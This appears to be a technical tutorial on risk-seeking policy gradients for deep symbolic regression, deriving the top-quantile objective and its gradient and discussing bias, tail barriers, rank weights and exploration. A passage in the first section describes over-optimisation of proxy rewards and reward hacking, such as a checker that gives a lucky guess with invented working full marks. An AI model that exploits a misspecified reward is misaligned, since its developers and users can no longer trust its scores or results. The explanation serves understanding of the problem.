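# Risk-seeking policy gradients: training only on the best-scoring samples, exploration, and over-optimisation of a fixed reward

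## Policy gradients, rewards and the case for training on the best samples

A risk-seeking policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that trains a generative model on only its best-scoring outputs. At each step, the model produces a batch of outputs and a scoring function grades them. The training algorithm discards all but the top fraction, for example the best 5 per cent, and adjusts the model to make outputs like those more probable. *Deep Symbolic Regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for finding a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the whole batch and aims for a good average score, whereas this method aims for high scores among the best outputs. It requires only a filter before the standard update and one correction to the arithmetic.

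### Generators, rewards and the mean objective

The generator is the model being trained, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. Given parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), it assigns a probability p(τ|θ) to every possible output τ, and running it draws an output from this distribution. Many generators write an output one token at a time, where a token is a word fragment or a mathematical symbol. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the token probabilities.

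A reward function R(τ) assigns a number to each output. Training usually aims to maximise the mean objective, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], which is the average reward over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a quantity that equals 1 with probability 70 per cent and 2 with probability 30 per cent has an expected value of 1.3, although no single draw equals 1.3 (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

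To raise J by small steps, an algorithm needs to know how J changes with θ. The reward function is no direct help, because it is often a black box such as a test suite, a human rater or a curve-fitting routine, and nobody can differentiate it with respect to the network's parameters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that none of this matters so long as the generator's own probabilities are differentiable. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the average is itself an average, and sampling can estimate it:

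$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau|\theta)}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau|\theta)\big]$$

The algorithm draws some outputs, finds for each one the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the output's reward R minus a constant b. Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym for the parts of the update rule. The "nonnegative factor" is the step size, the "offset reinforcement" is R − b, and the "characteristic eligibility" is the gradient of the log-probability.

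The constant b is the baseline. With b = 0 and rewards between 0 and 1, training pushes up the probability of every sampled output, and good outputs gain on bad ones only because their push is larger. With b = 0.5, an output that scores 0.9 is pushed up with weight 0.4, and an output that scores 0.3 is pushed down with weight 0.2. The choice of b does not change the gradient on average, because probabilities always sum to one, so the average of ∇log p is zero, and so is any constant times it. The reason to use a baseline is that a well-chosen one makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. Petersen and colleagues add that the estimate stays unbiased only if b does not depend on the current batch, and they mention a moving average of past rewards as a common choice. According to *BASIS* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, the widely used algorithms PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++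 all subtract a baseline and differ in how they construct it.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a dataset. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the equation in advance and fits its coefficients, whereas symbolic regression must also find the form. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. The traditional search method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas and improves it by mutation, crossover and selection.

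Petersen and colleagues replaced the population with a recurrent neural network that writes formulas token by token from a library such as {+, −, ×, ÷, sin, log, x, y, constant}. The network writes each formula from the outermost operation inwards. To produce sin(cx)/log(y), it emits ÷, then sin, ×, c and x for the numerator, then log and y for the denominator. Adjacent tokens in this sequence can be far apart in the formula, as x and log are here, on opposite sides of the division. The network therefore receives as input the parent and sibling of the token it is about to write, rather than just the previous token. The program also restricts the search by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero during writing. For instance, formulas must have 4 to 30 tokens, and no trigonometric function may sit inside another.

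A formula such as sin(cx)/log(y) still has a blank where the constant c should be. A standard numerical optimiser fills in the value that fits the data best, and only then does the formula get its reward,

R = 1 / (1 + NRMSE),

where NRMSE, the normalised root-mean-square error, is the typical size of the formula's errors divided by the standard deviation of the values it is supposed to predict. A perfect fit earns 1. A formula no better than always guessing the average has an NRMSE of 1 and earns 0.5, and an error a tenth of that size earns about 0.91.

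This reward measures how well a formula fits the data points, but a scientist who runs the search usually wants the law that produced them. The score that training optimises is the proxy reward, and what that score is meant to measure is the true objective. The two mostly agree on clean data, but on noisy data a formula can raise its reward by fitting the noise. Petersen and colleagues allowed for this in their noise experiments by counting a success if the correct formula appeared anywhere among the best trade-offs between reward and complexity at the end of training, even if a more complicated formula scored higher.

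The gap between proxy and objective is wider where people's wishes are harder to write down. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order the true objective would. Even an automatic checker can be misspecified by that standard. If it checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a lucky guess with invented working gets the same mark as a valid derivation.

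Goodhart's law is the general warning about such gaps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he was talking about statistical regularities, which tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. Over-optimisation is the machine learning version of this problem, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after the true objective has stopped improving or begun to fall.

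### Entropy, KL divergence and best-of-n

Training moves probability from some outputs to others, and entropy is one of two quantities that describe this change. It measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of −log p over the outputs, so it is high when many outputs are about equally likely and zero when one output is certain. In an example of Santana's, three outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.03 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm), and changing the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.64. A generator that puts most of its probability on a few outputs has low entropy, and Petersen and colleagues add an entropy bonus to their training objective.

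Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a trained generator p and a reference q, usually the generator before training, it is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p concentrates on outputs that are rare under q. Suppose p gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its divergence from a reference of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is about 0.085 nats, and from a reference of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 it is about 0.18 nats. A large KL divergence does not imply low entropy, because a generator can move far from its starting point and still produce varied outputs.

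Best-of-n sampling can also produce higher-scoring outputs, without any training. It draws n outputs from a fixed generator, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The distribution of kept outputs is tilted towards high scores, and Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from the generator as log n − (n−1)/n nats, which holds when tied scores are rare. The divergence is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Sixty times as many samples therefore add only about four nats, which is one reason to train the generator as well.

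### The expectation problem

The mean score can be a poor objective for someone who will keep only the best output. Suppose every formula from generator A scores 0.60, while each formula from generator B has a 95 per cent chance of scoring 0.30 and a 5 per cent chance of scoring 0.99. A has the higher mean, 0.60 against about 0.33. But in a run of 100 samples, B has a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one formula that scores 0.99, and A never produces one.

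Petersen and colleagues call this mismatch the "expectation problem". Policy gradients optimise the expected reward, but researchers judge symbolic regression, program synthesis and the automated design of neural networks by the best result of a search, or the best few. The mean is the right goal for many other tasks, such as robot walking, where one excellent walk does not make up for frequent falls.

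In principle, the two goals have the same optimum. If the generator could represent any distribution and training always found the optimum, the highest possible mean would come from writing the best formula every time. During training, however, the two goals can favour different changes. For generator B, improving the ordinary formulas from 0.30 to 0.50 raises the mean by 0.19, whereas doubling the frequency of the excellent ones raises it by about 0.03. An algorithm that maximises the mean is therefore likely to focus on turning poor formulas into passable ones. In symbolic regression, a passable formula often doesn't lead to the correct one, since a polynomial that roughly tracks a square root may share hardly any tokens with the square root itself.

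Petersen and colleagues point to two earlier attempts to get around this problem. Priority queue training keeps a list of the best outputs so far and trains the generator to imitate them, and a related method stores past outputs in a memory buffer. They argue that both suit only tasks where the same output always earns the same reward, because otherwise one lucky score can keep an output on the list indefinitely. They instead changed the objective, maximising the average reward over the best-scoring fraction ε of outputs rather than over all outputs. The system recovered far more benchmark formulas with this top-quantile objective than with the mean objective when everything else was unchanged.

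### The risk-averse ancestors

Risk-seeking policy gradients use mathematics developed for avoiding risk. In finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 5 per cent, it is a portfolio's average return on the worst twentieth of days, and an investor who maximises it gives up some average return for protection against large losses. Several earlier methods for optimising CVaR assumed that the decision-maker's choices do not affect the random events. That is reasonable for an investor too small to move share prices, but not in reinforcement learning, where changing the policy changes what happens next. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a REINFORCE-style gradient that also works in this case, and used it to train a risk-sensitive Tetris player. The baseline, which is a free choice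 in ordinary REINFORCE, must here be the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction. An estimator that omits it does not converge to the right gradient, however many samples it uses.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to training simulated robots. A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so they trained on many simulators with slightly different physical properties and updated the policy using only the worst-scoring fraction of runs. In one experiment, a one-legged hopping robot trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained on a range of masses, with updates from the worst 10 per cent of runs, stayed up across nearly every mass they tested. When the fraction was small, using only the worst runs from the first iteration onwards made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suspected that penalising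 bad runs so heavily restricted the exploration needed to find good ones, so they began with a few iterations on all the runs.

Petersen and colleagues reversed the inequality in this scheme. Their algorithm keeps the runs above a threshold near the top of the reward distribution, whereas the risk-averse methods keep those below a threshold near the bottom. They accept lower average and worst-case rewards in exchange for a higher best-case reward.

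The reversal does not make training more sample-efficient. With ε = 0.05 and a batch of 1,000 formulas, the network generates all 1,000 and the optimiser fits the constants in each, but 950 of them are used only to set the threshold. Sample inefficiency is also still a problem for risk-averse methods, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) aims to reduce it.

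## The top-quantile objective and its gradient

The top-quantile objective is the average reward of the outputs that reach a threshold q:

$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\big|\,R(\tau) \ge q(\theta)\big]$$

The threshold is the (1−ε)-quantile of the generator's rewards, so with ε = 0.05 it is the score that one output in twenty reaches. Setting ε to 1 recovers the mean objective. Shrinking ε towards zero moves the objective towards the best reward the generator can produce.

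The threshold q depends on the generator's parameters θ. As training improves the outputs, q rises, and a formula that scored above it early on may later fall below it. The gradient differs from the one in REINFORCE because q depends on θ.

### Deriving the gradient

The derivation follows Tamar and colleagues, with the inequality reversed as in Petersen and colleagues. Suppose first that rewards vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Let f(r;θ) be the probability density of the reward and M its largest possible value. The objective is then an integral over the upper tail:

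$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{q(\theta)}^{M} r\, f(r;\theta)\, dr$$

Both the integrand and the lower limit depend on θ. By the Leibniz rule, the derivative of the integral is the integral of the integrand's derivative, plus a term for the change in the lower limit.

$$\nabla J_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\int_q^M r\,\nabla f\, dr \;-\; q\, f(q)\,\nabla q\right]$$

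The second term is there because the integral loses a thin strip at its lower edge when q rises, and the outputs in that strip all have reward q. It is an awkward term, since it requires knowing how the threshold responds to every parameter of the network. But the definition of the threshold supplies the answer. The tail always holds probability ε, which is a constant, so the derivative of its mass is zero:

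$$\int_q^M \nabla f\, dr \;-\; f(q)\,\nabla q = 0$$

Hence f(q)∇q equals the integral of ∇f over the tail. Substituting this into the boundary term turns it into −q times that integral, and the two terms combine:

$$\nabla J_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_q^M (r - q)\,\nabla f(r;\theta)\, dr$$

One step remains, because f is the density of rewards, and nobody can compute it for a network that writes formulas. With q held at its current value, the integral is the derivative of the average amount by which rewards exceed q. That average comes out the same whether one takes it over rewards or over outputs, so the output probabilities p(τ|θ) can replace f. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p then gives

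$$\nabla J_\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau) - q)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau|\theta)\,\big|\,R(\tau) \ge q\big]$$

Tamar and colleagues reach the equivalent formula through a multidimensional version of the Leibniz rule.

The weight is R − q because the selected fraction has a fixed size, so any probability that moves into it displaces an equal amount at the bottom edge, where the reward is q. Suppose ε is 0.3, the threshold is 0.60, and training shifts one percentage point of probability from outputs below the threshold to outputs that score 0.95. The objective gains 0.95 × 0.01/0.3 from the new outputs and loses 0.60 × 0.01/0.3 from the displaced ones, for a net gain of about 0.012.

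### Why the threshold is not a free baseline

The formula looks like REINFORCE applied only to the selected outputs, with q as the baseline b, but q cannot be replaced by an arbitrary constant. REINFORCE allows any constant baseline because ∇log p averages to zero over all outputs. Over the selected outputs alone, the average is usually not zero. It equals 1/ε times the gradient of the probability of clearing the current threshold, so subtracting b instead of q adds (q − b)/ε times that gradient to the expected update.

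Tamar and colleagues give an example in which this error grows without limit. In its top-tail form, rewards follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and training selects the better half. The objective is θ + 0.80, so its true gradient is 1 for every θ. Without the threshold, the formula gives 1 + 0.80θ. This is about five times the true value at θ = 5. At θ = −2 it is about −0.6, so training would make the rewards worse. The sign flips because most of the selected rewards are negative, and the update lowers the probability of the best outputs in the batch.

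### The batch estimator and the algorithm

In practice, the algorithm estimates the threshold from the batch. With N samples and a batch threshold q̂, the estimator is

$$\nabla J_\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(R(\tau^{(i)}) - \hat q\big)\,\mathbf{1}\big[R(\tau^{(i)}) \ge \hat q\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau^{(i)}|\theta)$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Petersen and colleagues build it into the following loop for symbolic regression:

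1. Initialise the network.
2. Sample N formulas from it.
3. Fit the constants in each formula to the data.
4. Compute the reward of each formula.
5. Set q̂ to the (1−ε)-quantile of these rewards.
6. Discard every formula that scores below q̂.
7. Average (R − q̂)∇log p over the remaining formulas.
8. Compute the gradient of the entropy over the same formulas and multiply it by a small coefficient.
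9. Add the two gradients and move the parameters a small step in that direction.
10. If the batch contains a formula better than any before it, store it. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output the stored formula.

The entropy bonus in step 8 covers only the selected formulas, so it keeps the network's output probabilities spread out only along the paths that led to good results. The tuned settings were N = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and an entropy coefficient of 0.005.

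### One batch by hand

Suppose a batch of ten formulas earns the rewards in the first column below, and ε is 0.3, so the top three formulas are selected. If the threshold is the third-best reward, 0.60, the selected formulas get weights of 0, 0.10 and 0.35, each divided by εN = 3. The second column has the weights under the mean objective, with the batch average of 0.425 as the baseline.

| Reward | Mean objective (divide by 10) | Top-quantile, threshold 0.60 (divide by 3) | Top-quantile, threshold 0.50 (divide by 3) |
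|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.325 | – | – |
| 0.15 | −0.275 | – | – |
| 0.20 | −0.225 | – | – |
| 0.30 | −0.125 | – | – |
| 0.35 | −0.075 | – | – |
| 0.40 | −0.025 | – | – |
| 0.50 | +0.075 | – | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.175 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | +0.275 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | +0.525 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The mean objective pushes four formulas up and six down, while the top-quantile objective pushes two up and none down. The other formulas still lose some probability because probabilities must sum to one. After division, the best formula has a weight of 0.117 under the top-quantile objective, compared with 0.053 under the mean objective. Without subtracting the threshold, the selected formulas would have weights of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, and the update would distinguish less sharply between the best formula and the third best.

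The last column uses a different definition of the quantile. Tamar and colleagues sort the rewards from worst to best and take the ⌈αN⌉-th, where α is their symbol for the selected fraction. If we count from the best reward instead, this rule picks the third-best here. Petersen and colleagues define the quantile as the smallest value z such that at least a fraction 1−ε of rewards are at or below z. Seven of the ten rewards are at or below 0.50, so their threshold is 0.50. Software that interpolates between neighbouring rewards can return a value in between, such as 0.53. The choice matters in a batch of ten, where the best formula's weight is 3.5 times the second best's under the first rule and 2.25 times under the second. In a batch of 1,000, neighbouring rewards near the threshold are usually so close that the choice hardly matters.

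### Discarded samples and noisy gradients

Only about εN samples contribute to each update, so the gradient estimate is noisy when ε is small. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) state that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/ε relative to ordinary policy gradients, or 20 at ε = 0.05. They also prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance by at least a factor of 1/ε.

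Risk-averse training can sometimes come close to that ideal. Tamar and colleagues trained their Tetris player on the worst 1 per cent of 200 games per update, which left two games to learn from. When they altered the game's random transitions to make bad games more frequent, and reweighted the results to compensate, training converged more than twice as fast. This method requires randomness in the environment that the experimenter can control. In symbolic regression the dataset is fixed and all the randomness comes from the generator, so sampling from the top tail would require already knowing how to write good formulas.

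*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* instead adds a term that improves the quantile itself, which lets every sample contribute. Its experiments cover risk-averse tasks. The top-quantile objective also allows a freely chosen baseline if the algorithm keeps the whole batch. The algorithm replaces each reward with its excess over q, or with zero if the reward is below q, and then subtracts a constant from all N values. In the worked batch with threshold 0.60, the average excess is 0.045. Subtracting it gives the two best formulas weights of 0.305 and 0.055 and the other eight −0.045 each. A good constant can reduce the noise, but the algorithm must then compute gradients for all the samples it would otherwise have discarded.

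### Bias from estimating the threshold

The gradient estimate is biased because the batch threshold is an estimate of the generator's true threshold, computed from the same samples that the update weights. In an extreme case, with 20 samples and ε = 0.05, the algorithm selects one formula. If the threshold is the reward of the worst selected formula, it is the reward of the only one selected, so that formula's weight is zero and the network never learns from its rewards, however good the formula is.

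With k selected samples, the same rule always gives the lowest-scoring one zero weight, and the average update is only (k−1)/k of its correct size. This is a reduction of a third in the worked batch and 2 per cent at k = 50. Using the next reward below the selected samples as the threshold, as in the last column of the table, removes this reduction.

A subtler error remains because the threshold varies from batch to batch. With batches of 1,000, the share of the generator's outputs that score above the 51st-best reward averages 5.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Each update therefore estimates the gradient for a slightly different selected fraction.

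Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes as the batch size N grows, and that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N if the reward distribution is smooth around the threshold. Their proof that training converges to a local optimum requires the batch size to keep growing, but it can grow slowly. For example, (log i)⁴ samples at step i is enough, which is about 2,300 at step 1,000 and 36,000 at step one million. Petersen and colleagues use a fixed batch size, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their algorithm. At 1,000 samples per batch, the bias is probably a smaller problem than the noise.

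### Right-or-wrong rewards

The derivation assumed continuous rewards, but many tasks have rewards that tie. A test suite that a program either passes or fails gives 1 or 0. Ties make even the definition of the objective ambiguous. Suppose a generator succeeds with probability p = 0.02 and ε is 0.05. The threshold is 0, every output reaches it, and the conditional average is just p. The natural repair is to average over exactly the top 5 per cent of probability, including only as many of the tied failures as fit. The objective is then 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and in general

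$$J_\varepsilon = \min(1,\; p/\varepsilon)$$

When the success rate p is below ε, the objective equals p/ε, so its gradient points in the same direction as the mean objective's but is 1/ε times as large. When p is above ε, every selected sample is a success, so the objective stays at its maximum and its gradient is zero.

The batch estimator behaves the same way. With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.05, a batch with 40 successes has a threshold of 0, and each success gets a weight of 1/50. A batch with 60 successes has a threshold of 1, and every weight is zero. Because the number of successes varies from batch to batch, learning fades out gradually around a true success rate of 5 per cent. At 7 per cent, fewer than one batch in a hundred produces an update.

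For most uses, a 5 per cent success rate is far too low to stop at, because the generator has only a 64 per cent chance of solving a problem in 20 attempts. The max@k objectives for language models avoid this cut-off, since the expected best of k samples keeps rising until the success rate p reaches 1. A larger ε also raises the success rate at which learning stops, but it moves the objective closer to the mean.

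### The tail barrier

The zero gradient with right-or-wrong rewards is one case of a problem called the tail barrier, in which every selected sample's reward equals the threshold. Every weight R − q̂ is then zero, so the batch affects the generator only through the entropy bonus.

Greenberg and colleagues introduced the term "blindness to success" for a problem in risk-averse training, where the tied rewards are at the bottom. Their example is a maze with a short path and a long path to a target. A guard sometimes watches the short path and demands a payment that can be large, so a risk-averse agent should learn to take the long one. Early in training, however, 90 per cent of runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and they all end with the same low score. The worst 5 per cent of runs therefore all have the same score, and an algorithm that learns only from them gets no gradient. It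 also ignores the few runs that reach the target, because they are not among the worst.

They also bound the chance of escaping a zero gradient. Their result applies to the top tail if the sign of the rewards is reversed. If a generator with right-or-wrong rewards and a 25 per cent success rate is trained with ε = 0.05, batches of 400 and no entropy bonus, the probability that any of the next million batches produces a non-zero update is below one in ten million.

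The barrier does less harm at the top, however, because a risk-seeking algorithm always keeps its best samples, while a risk-averse one discards the successes it needs to learn from. If most formulas in a batch score exactly 0.80 and one scores 0.90, the better formula has positive weight, so the update makes it more probable. The gradient is zero only if no formula in the batch beats the tied score. The generator then has no better example to learn from, although it could still learn to write the tied formulas more often.

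Not all remedies from risk-averse training transfer to risk-seeking training. Greenberg and colleagues start by training on every run and gradually reduce the selected fraction to its target, a schedule that *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes as a cure for vanishing gradients. With right-or-wrong rewards and a risk-seeking objective, the same schedule would lower the ceiling on the success rate as training went on. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to discrete rewards, and report no trouble with the discrete scores in Tetris. Noise breaks ties, but when all the selected samples are successes, the weights are only as large as the noise, so the gradient is tiny instead of zero.

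Symbolic regression has a nearly continuous reward, so exact ties between different formulas should be rarer. But the network may still produce the same formula several times in one batch, or write x + x in one place and 2x in another. Rounding can also cause ties. In *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2026) prove that any continuous function that squeezes an unbounded score into a fixed range can make different scores numerically equal. With the reward 1/(1 + NRMSE), for example, errors of one part in a billion and one part in ten billion both give exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof shows that tail barriers are possible, but the paper doesn't report how often they occur in training. Bastiani and colleagues warn that when one does occur, only the entropy bonus is still changing the network, which "starts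 to explore wildly".

### Rank-based weights

Bastiani and colleagues replace the reward difference by a weight that depends only on a sample's rank in the batch:

$$w(\tau) = \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples with a higher reward than } \tau}{\varepsilon N}\right)$$

The constant λ sets the overall scale, and Bastiani and colleagues use 0.2. In the worked batch, the three best formulas get weights of λ, 2λ/3 and λ/3, compared with 0.35, 0.10 and 0 before. If all three scored 0.95, each would get λ, whereas the reward differences would all be zero. Every selected sample has a positive weight, so a tail barrier cannot occur. The weights also stay bounded when the reward does not. This matters for Bastiani and colleagues' reward, which is based on the Bayesian information criterion and can be arbitrarily large.

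Ties can still cause trouble outside the selected fraction. If rewards are right-or-wrong, ε = 0.05 and 10 of 1,000 samples succeed, each of the 990 failures has only ten samples above it. The formula therefore gives each failure a weight of 0.8λ, almost as much as a success. The updates from successes and failures largely cancel, so learning is slow exactly when successes are rare. Above a success rate of 5 per cent, failures get no weight, and the rank-based weights keep raising the success rate where the original estimator would have stopped. Bastiani and colleagues avoid most large ties by using a continuous reward and removing duplicate formulas from each batch.

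Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the rank weights. The closest one replaces GRPO, which here means several updates per batch with limits on how far each can move the generator, with a standard risk-seeking policy gradient. On 119 physics formulas, the share of correct formulas recovered fell from 41.6 to 37.2 per cent on clean data and from 30.9 to 27.2 per cent with 10 per cent noise. Without GRPO, the system also found its final formula later, at epoch 257 on average instead of epoch 168. These differences reflect the repeated, limited updates at least as much as the weights. On a larger clean benchmark, the full system recovered 41.8 per cent of formulas, against 24.8 per cent for the method of Petersen and colleagues with fitted constants. But it also used a different network, a different reward and batches of 1,000 formulas, while the listed settings for the older method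 give batches of 100, which leave only five formulas per update at ε = 0.05.

### Unbiased for which objective?

Bastiani and colleagues also state that the rank-weighted gradient is "unbiased". An estimator is unbiased if its average equals the quantity it is meant to estimate, so this claim is true only if the average of the rank-weighted gradient equals the gradient of some objective.

Weights based only on reward ranks cannot give the gradient of the top-quantile objective, because that gradient depends on how far each reward exceeds the threshold. For example, raising the best reward in the worked batch from 0.95 to 0.99 changes the gradient but not the rank weights.

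The objective also cannot be the average of the rank weight itself, treated as a new reward. With continuous rewards, this average is λε/2 for every generator, because an output's rank depends only on how it compares with the same generator's other outputs. Similarly, the average finishing place in a race is the same however fast the runners are. Since the average is constant, its gradient is zero.

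The proof by Bastiani and colleagues substitutes the true quantile for the batch estimate and then follows the argument of Tamar and colleagues, treating the rank weight as an ordinary bounded reward. This works if the weights are frozen, so that each output keeps its weight under the current generator while the parameters change. The weight falls to zero at the edge of the selected fraction, so the formula needs no further threshold. With frozen weights, the gradient is correct for one step, after which the ranks and therefore the objective have changed. Estimating the ranks from the same batch used for the gradient also introduces the usual bias. Tamar and colleagues proved only that the bias of their estimator disappears as batches grow.

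The sequence of frozen objectives does not, in general, add up to a single objective that training climbs. Consider a generator with three possible scores, where the highest has probability h, the middle one has probability m, and h + m is less than ε. In a large batch, the average rank-weighted update is proportional to

$$(h + m)\,\nabla h + m\,\nabla m$$

If this were the gradient of some function H(h, m), the derivative of H with respect to h would be h + m, and its derivative with respect to m would be m. Differentiating the first with respect to m gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to h gives 0. For a smooth function these two mixed derivatives must be equal, so no such H exists. Spreading each score into a narrow continuous cluster changes the coefficients, but there is still no such H.

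The rank-weighted update can still be useful because it makes high-ranking outputs more probable at each step and its size does not depend on the scale of the reward. But the convergence proof of Tamar and colleagues does not apply to it, because the proof assumes a fixed objective.

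## What training on the best samples does to exploration

When a generator tries unusual outputs, most of them score below the baseline, and the mean objective makes those outputs less likely. Under the top-quantile objective, an output below the threshold gets a weight of zero, however far below it falls. The generator can therefore keep trying unusual outputs as long as a few of them score above the threshold. A rare high score also gets a much larger share of the update, because only a few samples have any weight and the weight grows with the distance above the threshold.

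### An example with three outputs

Suppose a generator can produce only three outputs. A is common and passable, with probability 0.90 and reward 0.6. B is bad, with probability 0.09 and reward 0.2. C is rare and excellent, with probability 0.01 and reward 1.0. The generator is a softmax, so each output i has its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ).

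The average reward is 0.568. For a softmax, the gradient of the mean objective with respect to an output's logit is the output's probability times (its reward minus the average), which is +0.0288 for A, −0.0331 for B and +0.0043 for C. The logit of C rises, but the change in an output's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all logits, which is 0.0230 here. The log-probability of C therefore changes at a rate of 0.0043 − 0.0230, or about −0.019. The update makes the best output less probable even though the gradient is exact, with no sampling noise.

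This happens because A is also above average. B lowers the average to 0.568, so A is 0.032 above it. C is 0.432 above it, but A is ninety times as common, so A's logit rises almost seven times as fast as C's.

For the top-quantile objective with ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.6, because C alone cannot fill the top 5 per cent. Most of the generator's probability is tied at exactly that reward, so the calculation needs a form of the objective that handles ties:

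$$J_\varepsilon = q + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; R - q)\big]$$

This is the average over exactly the top 5 per cent of probability, here one percentage point of C and four of A. It equals 0.6 + (0.01 × 0.4)/0.05 = 0.68. A small change in the logits leaves the threshold at 0.6, so near this point the objective is 0.6 plus 8 times the probability of C. Following its gradient raises the log-probability of C at a rate of about 0.14.

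The table gives the rate of change of each log-probability. The fourth column keeps the mean objective's weights but drops every output that scores below average.

| Output | Probability, reward | Mean objective | Mean objective, above-average outputs only | Top-quantile objective, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.6 | +0.006 | +0.0001 | −0.007 |
| B | 0.09, 0.2 | −0.056 | −0.002 | +0.057 |
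| C | 0.01, 1.0 | −0.019 | +0.005 | +0.144 |

Dropping the penalty on B is enough to turn the fall in C into a small rise. Raising the cut-off from the average to the threshold then removes A from the update too, leaving C as the only output with any weight. The objective also divides by ε, which makes the numbers in the last column 20 times larger, but a smaller step size would cancel this. The pseudocode of Petersen and colleagues averages over every sample that reaches the threshold, which is 91 per cent of samples in this example instead of 5 per cent. The rate for C would then be about +0.008.

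The top-quantile objective makes B more probable, although it is the worst output. Raising C's logit lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so A's falls ten times as far as B's. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, then by the time C reaches 5 per cent, B has grown to about 16 per cent and the average reward has fallen from 0.568 to about 0.557. Training then stops, because C fills the whole selected fraction and the gradient is zero. This is good enough for a search, since a batch of 100 now has a 99.4 per cent chance of containing C.

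### How the mean objective gets stuck

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse the same effect for any number of outputs and call it "self-trapping". When one mediocre output has nearly all the probability, worse outputs keep the average below its reward, so the update reinforces it at almost full strength. The best output has a larger advantage, but its tiny probability scales down its update. With three outputs, and when A is already very common, the logit of C outpaces that of A only if

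$$\frac{p_C}{p_B} \;\ge\; \frac{R_A - R_B}{2\,(R_C - R_A)}$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5, so C would have to be at least half as common as B, but it is only a ninth as common. If the gradient is exact, the trap is temporary because training gradually removes B. The probability of C falls from 1 per cent to about 0.62 per cent before it begins to recover.

The delay can be long when the best output is only slightly better than the second-best. Mei and Osband use three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best option starts out five times as common as the best, so training moves towards it first, and training on the mean objective takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already compared this start with one that gives the best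 option a probability of 0.05 and the second-best 0.01. From there, the generator was close to optimal after 100 steps. The same paper proves that if all options start out equally probable and the step size is suitable, the probability of the best option never falls below its starting value.

Mei and Osband's remedy multiplies each term of the gradient by a factor that depends on the output's advantage and rarity. In its limiting form, the factor removes every below-average output, as in the fourth column of the table. They prove that, with this form, the best output becomes more probable from almost every starting point near a suboptimal output. Their method isn't a top-quantile method, because it keeps every above-average output, but it shows that the penalties on bad outputs cause the trap.

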